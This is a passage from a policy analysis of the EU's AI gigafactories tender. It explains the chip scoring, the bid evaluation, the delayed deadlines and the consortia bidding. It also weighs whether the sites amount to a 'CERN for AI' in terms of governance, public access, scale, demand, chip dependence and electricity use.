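where C is the number of operations per second the chip can perform and M is the number its memory can keep supplied. The slower of the two dominates the result. For 8-bit numbers, Nvidia's published figures for the H100 give C ≈ 1,979 trillion and M ≈ 1,675 trillion, so P is about 907 trillion. EuroHPC then takes a weighted sum over all precisions. Eight-bit work counts for 37.5%, 16-bit for 35%, 4-bit for 22.5% and 32-bit for 5%. The H100 comes to 501, which EuroHPC sets equal to 1.

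The weight given to 4-bit arithmetic favours new chips. The H100 has no 4-bit mode and scores zero there, while about 30% of the score of its successor, the B200, comes from 4-bit work. Such low precision suits running finished models better than training them, so for a team that wants to train a frontier model, 100,000 H100-equivalents of new chips are probably worth noticeably less than 100,000 H100s.

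These counts apply to the rules EuroHPC published in July. On 19 November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels was now demanding more powerful chips, which pushed consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive models.

The electricity requirement suggests bigger sites than the minimum computing capacity does. By phase 2, a Lot 1 site must support a computing load of 120 megawatts and a Lot 2 site 150 megawatts. A GB300 rack draws around 140 kilowatts, so 75,000 H100-equivalents in such racks would need only about 32 megawatts. EuroHPC may have based the requirement on the power consumption of actual H100s, or it may expect consortia to build far beyond the minimum. Bidders can argue that a lower load is sufficient.

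### How EuroHPC will choose

A consortium qualifies if its members together have an average annual turnover of more than €200 million and have recently built and run a data centre of at least 5 megawatts, a thirtieth of the load a Lot 2 site must eventually carry. A body under European control has to lead the consortium, but American companies may join.

Five to seven technical experts and a separate group of financial experts then assess each bid, and EuroHPC's governing board makes the final selection. The score is

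0.5 × quality + 0.25 × scale and service + 0.25 × price,

with each part running from 0 to 100. Technical merit and financial feasibility each make up 40% of the quality score, and the expected benefit to Europe makes up the remaining 20%. A bid with fewer than 60 points for quality drops out.

Half of the marks for scale and service depend on the number of chips. In Lot 2, a consortium that offers only the minimum in both phases gets 10 of these 50 marks, while one that offers 70,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase and 200,000 in the second gets all 50, with no credit for offering more. After weighting, the difference is 10 points in the final score.

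To score price, EuroHPC divides what a bidder charges per chip-hour by the chip's score in the conversion table, so bidders can charge more for faster chips. The lowest adjusted price scores 100, and one twice as high scores 50, which lowers the bid's overall score by 12.5 points. These weights make it hard to win with size or a low price alone, because quality counts for half the result. Experts also have to judge the bidder's financing and business plan, which count for a fifth of the result, in a market that changes every few months.

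EuroHPC can select a site only if the host country's government has made a firm contribution to phase 1. If higher-ranked bids have used up a country's budget, the next bid there is passed over, whatever its score. This keeps the EU from paying alone, but a weaker bid could win because its government had money ready. Good bids that miss out go on a reserve list for a year, which EuroHPC can extend by up to another year.

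Consortia may spread a gigafactory over several countries, with one site in each. At least one site must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents by phase 2, and a second site with 50,000 would put the pair in Lot 2. If only one site is full-scale, the EU divides its money among the sites in proportion to their size. For example, a Lot 2 consortium that opened with 40,000 H100-equivalents in one country and 10,000 in another would receive €160 million for the first site and €40 million for the second. The countries can also pool their contributions.

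According to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026), Spain and Portugal have committed €200 million for phase 1, exactly what a Lot 2 project needs to match the EU's contribution. But as of 21 October the two countries had not agreed on the gigafactory, and Spain had secured only €50 million for phase 2, while matching the EU's maximum would take €800 million. States can raise their phase 2 commitments later. In September, Economía Digital's *Así va la carrera europea por la gigafactoría de IA* (2026) had ranked Spain last for phase 2 funding, though it compared Spain with the countries in Lot 1.

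### Timetable and bids up to early December 2026

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids by then is, on its own, weak evidence of low demand, since companies rarely submit a bid of up to 300 pages three weeks early.

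EuroHPC delayed the process again on 5 November, extending the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 to give all member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The regulation requires these commitments before the tender opens, so that bidders know which governments will pay, but EuroHPC had allowed provisional ones from states whose budgets were not ready. More than three months into the tender, some potential bidders in Lot 1 evidently still could not count on funding from their governments. Anyone who had already submitted a bid in either lot had to resubmit it because EuroHPC replaced the electronic links.

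El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), a 30 November report based on unnamed sources, says that the Lot 2 deadline has also been extended, to 30 December, because bidders needed more time to prepare. By that account, both lots were still open in early December 2026 and EuroHPC had not chosen any sites.

Likely bidders include a Spanish consortium for Lot 2, which brings together the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. In the Czech Republic, the network operator České Radiokomunikace wants to build one of the seven sites, as Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne* (2026) reported in November. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winners obtain chips.

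EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) set out a plan to select the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. After the latest delay, the Commission still expected to award contracts in early 2027, which leaves little time to evaluate Lot 1. If the consortia sign in the spring and use the full 18 months, the first phase will open in the autumn of 2028. They have up to a year to expand once phase 2 funding arrives, so most sites are unlikely to reach full size before 2029.

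## Do the gigafactories amount to a CERN for AI?

Ursula von der Leyen compared the gigafactories with CERN in a speech in Paris on 10 February 2025 (IEU Monitoring, 2025). She said that American companies had announced similar projects, but that in Europe computing power would be "a service accessible to all". Researchers and start-ups would use first-class machines, companies would pool their data, and hospitals could safely train models on their own scans and genomic records. Like CERN, the sites would be open to talent from all over the world. She acknowledged that the gigafactories would differ from CERN in needing more capital and private companies that were "fully involved".

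In their Science|Business viewpoint, Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of taking over a popular idea and changing its meaning. They count independence from industry among the reasons for CERN's success and note that CERN protects it by relying on public money alone. Both sit on the board of CAIRNE, which has promoted its own central laboratory since 2018. They therefore have a stake in who uses the name "CERN for AI", but their criteria are easy to check against the tender.

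Other experts were mostly kinder, though all were judging an announcement with few details. In *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (Hogan, 2025), Nebojša Nakićenović, deputy chair of the Commission's scientific advisers, called the plan "a great initiative" and said it was consistent with the distributed institute the advisers had recommended. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations found the funding "very promising" but wanted to know where the sites would be and how they would be run. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that CERN's founders had pooled their money to advance fundamental science, not just to build bigger facilities.

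### CERN's five features

The July 2026 tender supplies most of the missing details. The table compares the gigafactories with RAISE, the Commission's virtual institute for AI in science, and with the laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations proposed.

| Feature of CERN | Gigafactories | RAISE | Centre for Future Generations' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with compulsory contributions | No, contracts of 6.5 years | No, Horizon Europe grants | No, a joint undertaking |
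| Common laboratory with its own researchers | No | No, a virtual network | Yes |
| Scientific mission set by the members | No, consortia follow the market | Partly, through EU research programmes | Mostly, alongside economic aims |
| Open results and access | Partly, through the public share | Mostly | Partly, with limits on dangerous models |
| Scale beyond any single member | No | No | Yes, by the standards of 2024 |

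CERN was founded by treaty, whereas each gigafactory has a framework contract that covers up to 18 months of construction and five years of service. CERN took about ten years just to build the Large Hadron Collider. Governments can choose whether to back a gigafactory and how much to pledge, but CERN's members must contribute.

The Centre for Future Generations' plan fails the same test because it recommends a joint undertaking for the sake of speed. The drawback is visible in EuroHPC, also a joint undertaking, since the money for the gigafactories' second phase depends on the EU setting up a successor to it. Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of willing states to found a laboratory on CERN's model, which could pass the test but would take longer.

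A gigafactory's staff would run the machines and help customers use them. The researchers would work for the customers, and most would probably connect remotely. Many physicists also analyse CERN's data from their own universities, but CERN employs the accelerator experts who design its next machine, whereas a gigafactory consortium would buy its next machine from Nvidia or a competitor. The planned European Future AI Lab could become the research laboratory that the gigafactories would lack, but it is a separate organisation and will need to secure computing time.

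The consortium would also set the goals. EuroHPC JU describes a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" in which public authorities act only as an anchor customer. A Public Governance Body must approve any substantial change to a site's ownership, finances or strategic purpose, but unlike CERN's council, it has no research programme to direct. CERN's convention rules out military work, while the tender gives defence-related research as an example of what a gigafactory might host under tighter security.

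### Who gets access, and under whose rules

The EU and the member states buy computing time for "public interest users", mainly scientists, AI developers, public administrations and small companies, while all other users are commercial customers.

Kyosovska and Renda (2025), in *EU plans for AI (giga)factories*, a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, expected commercial customers to get more than 65% of the capacity. At that time, the public was due to provide 35% of the capital. The July tender will probably leave public users with less than a third, because the EU and the states now buy time at an hourly price. The EU pays up to 17% of the equipment cost and the states match it, so the public share of the time is at most

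s = 0.34 × c / p,

where p is the price per hour and c is the hourly cost of the equipment alone, spread over five years of continuous use. The public would get the full 34% only from a consortium that charged nothing for electricity, staff, buildings or profit. For a large site that opens with 40,000 H100-equivalents and €1.18 billion of equipment, c is about €0.67. At a price of €1 an hour, the public share is 23%. States may buy extra time, but state aid rules then apply.

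EuroHPC promotes the gigafactories to commercial customers by saying that their models and data would stay under their "exclusive control", whereas CERN has to publish its findings. Von der Leyen's promise of a service for all holds in a limited sense, since public users get a reserved share and others can pay.

Some of those paying customers may be American cloud companies. The tender lists hyperscalers among the possible anchor customers and lets them keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity they rent and the services they sell on it. EuroHPC exempts those services from the rules on sovereignty and keeping data in the EU that cover the rest of the site. For example, the sovereignty rules would cover a hospital's data if it bought an AI service from a Spanish gigafactory's consortium, but might not if it bought one from an American company renting part of the same building. EU data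 protection law would apply in both cases.

EuroHPC has added several safeguards:

- A coordinator under European control must lead each consortium and have real decision-making power. Evaluators look beyond majority ownership to vetoes, board seats and financial ties.
- The coordinator or the host organisation must run the critical systems from inside the EU with its own qualified staff.
- Each site must screen its users, including those who come through a hyperscaler. The Public Governance Body must approve any access agreement with a non-EU organisation that might endanger the EU's security or strategic interests.

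The first of these protections is a condition of entry. Evaluators score the bidders' plans for the other two, so those two may vary from site to site.

Open Future, a digital policy think tank, objects that the customers large enough to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to be the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It cites the Commission's finding that data centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment faster. EuroHPC answers that large customers can keep a site financially viable at first, while the consortium follows a "time-bound strategy" to bring in more European ones. That is a reasonable way to start a business, but the bidders write the strategy themselves, and a consortium with a reliable American tenant will have little reason to replace it with dozens of small European ones.

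### Scale

By the second phase, a large gigafactory must support a computing load of at least 150 megawatts. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre then operating, had 946 megawatts. A large gigafactory would have about a sixth of that. The minimum for all seven sites together is

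4 × 120 + 3 × 150 = 930 megawatts,

slightly less than Colossus 2 alone. They would also start much smaller. EuroHPC gives 20–50 megawatts as an indication for the first phase of a large site and 15–30 for a medium one. Consortia may build more than the minimum.

xAI, which owns Colossus 2, got the first 100,000 chips of that system's predecessor running in 122 days. *The AI Gigafactory* (Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou, 2026) attributes that speed to relaxed regulation and disregard for the environment, so Europe has good reasons not to copy it. The delay is still a disadvantage, because the Commission was aiming for working gigafactories by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), and the American sites will have grown by then.

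Private companies are also building on this scale in Europe. The Good Lobby (2026) lists a site in Narvik, Norway, where OpenAI and its partners plan to install 100,000 chips, and one in Sines, Portugal, where Microsoft and Nscale intend to have more than 66,000 by late 2027. If the chips in Narvik are Nvidia GB300s, they would be equivalent to 455,000 H100s under EuroHPC's conversion table, over four times the minimum for a large gigafactory. One big company or member state could afford a site that costs €4–5 billion, so the argument that led twelve countries to found CERN does not apply.

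The sites would still help European users. The Commission expects the seven gigafactories to more than double the capacity of the EU's 19 AI factories, according to ChinaTechNews' *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026). A university group with no computing budget gains little from a private site in Narvik, however large.

### Whether they are good policy anyway

Kyosovska and Renda conclude that Europe is getting a distributed network "rather than a 'CERN for AI'". They tested whether the EU was putting its AI centres in the right places. They scored European regions from 0 to 100 on AI publications, patents and venture capital for AI start-ups, added the three scores and compared the ranking with the locations of the 13 AI factories announced before October 2025. Of the 20 leading regions, only Île-de-France, Stuttgart and Cologne had a factory. Nine of the 13 factories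 were going to places that already had a EuroHPC supercomputer. Most pairs of factory regions had no joint AI patents.

These results concern the smaller AI factories, and EuroHPC has yet to choose any gigafactory sites. Distance from research centres is also a weak objection, because scientists can use the machines remotely. Kyosovska and Renda acknowledge that the United States also separates the two, with researchers in Silicon Valley and data centres in Virginia and Texas.

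Kyosovska and Renda's electricity figures are more worrying, because only the Swedish factory and, to some extent, the Finnish one had prices close to those of the American and Chinese centres in the comparison. They therefore want gigafactories concentrated in a few areas with efficient, low-carbon power. The tender encourages spreading them out, since every site needs a government willing to pay for it, and governments prefer to pay for sites at home.

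Portugal's bid to host a gigafactory at Sines rests on the site's power supply, undersea cables and deep-water port, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). In a later interview, *European AI gigafactories*, Kyosovska ranks Portugal just behind Scandinavia and Austria for electricity prices and renewable energy.

The CEPS study is less clear about what the gigafactories will be for. Kyosovska and Renda write in one place that the sites will target large-scale inference (running finished models), and in another that they are mainly for training new ones. The tender covers both, but its details lean towards inference, because finished services take 40–50% of the public time in the first phase and the chip scores reward low-precision arithmetic. That would help a town hall seeking a translation service more than a team training a frontier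 model.

Kyosovska and Renda would reserve some of the computing time for open models and attach research programmes on safety and reliability to the sites. This would bring the gigafactories closer to CERN's openness and sense of mission, and the EU could do it without a treaty. They also suggest large projects on alternatives to today's generative AI, such as chips modelled on the brain, which might use far less energy. Europe has expertise in this area, but nobody has shown that such chips can replace current ones for general-purpose models.

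#### Demand

Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou report on a round table with four experts in Amsterdam in March 2026. All four doubted the business case and saw little demand from European industry. One questioned whether many start-ups want to develop large models of their own. Another thought that engineers at start-ups would choose whatever was efficient and easy to use over a sovereign alternative. These are the opinions of a small panel, but they fit the CEPS study, which reports that only 13.5% of European enterprises used AI in 2024. Use has presumably grown a good deal since.

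The Commission often cites the 76 expressions of interest it received in 2025 as a sign of enthusiasm. These came from companies that wanted to build gigafactories, so they are poor evidence that anyone wants to rent them. When the tender opened, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave a different reason for building them, calling access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity". By that argument, Europe should have the capacity even if the market would not provide it yet. Open Future answers that building ahead of demand steers European AI towards methods that need very large computers.

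Signed customers would be better evidence than either argument, and EuroHPC asks bidders for letters of intent and contracts. České Radiokomunikace, the Czech bidder, has agreements with Spain's Multiverse Computing and Germany's Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts, according to Sedlák in *Sliby vs. realita*. That could fill much of a medium site when it opens, but probably not the 120 megawatts it must support later. The agreements show that some European companies will commit to a gigafactory in advance, though seven sites would need many more such agreements.

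#### American chips

Kyosovska and Renda expect Nvidia to be by far the main chip supplier. Developers also depend on Nvidia's proprietary software, CUDA, because programs written with it take work to move to another company's chips. Moving a model from LUMI, the Finnish supercomputer that uses AMD chips, to Spain's or Italy's Nvidia machines takes similar work. Kyosovska and Renda want Nvidia to be required to open CUDA to competitors, but they concede that the EU has little bargaining power because it has virtually no alternative to foreign chips. They advise the EU to buy American chips now and gradually develop European ones.

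The tender takes a similar approach. Consortia are supposed to have European-controlled software, open-source where possible, within four years of opening, and EuroHPC encourages them to add European chips by the second phase. The Czech bidder plans to have its Nvidia servers assembled in Pardubice and to run open-source software on them. Assembly in Europe does little to reduce the dependence, since the chips still come from Nvidia. The software matters more because it could make it cheaper to change suppliers later. Until then, European control will mostly cover the data and the sites' daily operations. If the United States restricted chip exports, the existing machines would keep working, but the gigafactories could not expand.

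Chips also lose value quickly. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou warn that hardware bought for the gigafactories could be out of date before the sites open. The tender shifts much of this risk to the consortia, which choose when to buy their chips and receive no public money until their sites open. But bidders have to quote prices for the whole contract. If the price of computing keeps falling, public buyers could be paying well above the market rate by the fifth year.

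#### Electricity

Kyosovska and Renda estimate that each gigafactory will use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. A large site running constantly at 150 megawatts would consume

150 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.3 terawatt-hours a year,

roughly as much as 375,000 European households, before cooling. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou add that the Commission is reportedly considering exemptions from environmental rules for the gigafactories.

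EuroHPC replies that the sites must follow best practice in saving energy and water. Efficiency reduces the demand for power but doesn't add to the supply, so Kyosovska and Renda want the gigafactories to run on additional renewable energy. The minimum load of all seven sites comes to about 8 terawatt-hours a year, only some 0.3% of the EU's electricity consumption, but it would strain local grids. The grids in Dublin, Frankfurt and Amsterdam are already close to their limits, and a gigafactory there would compete with electric cars, heat pumps and factories for connections.
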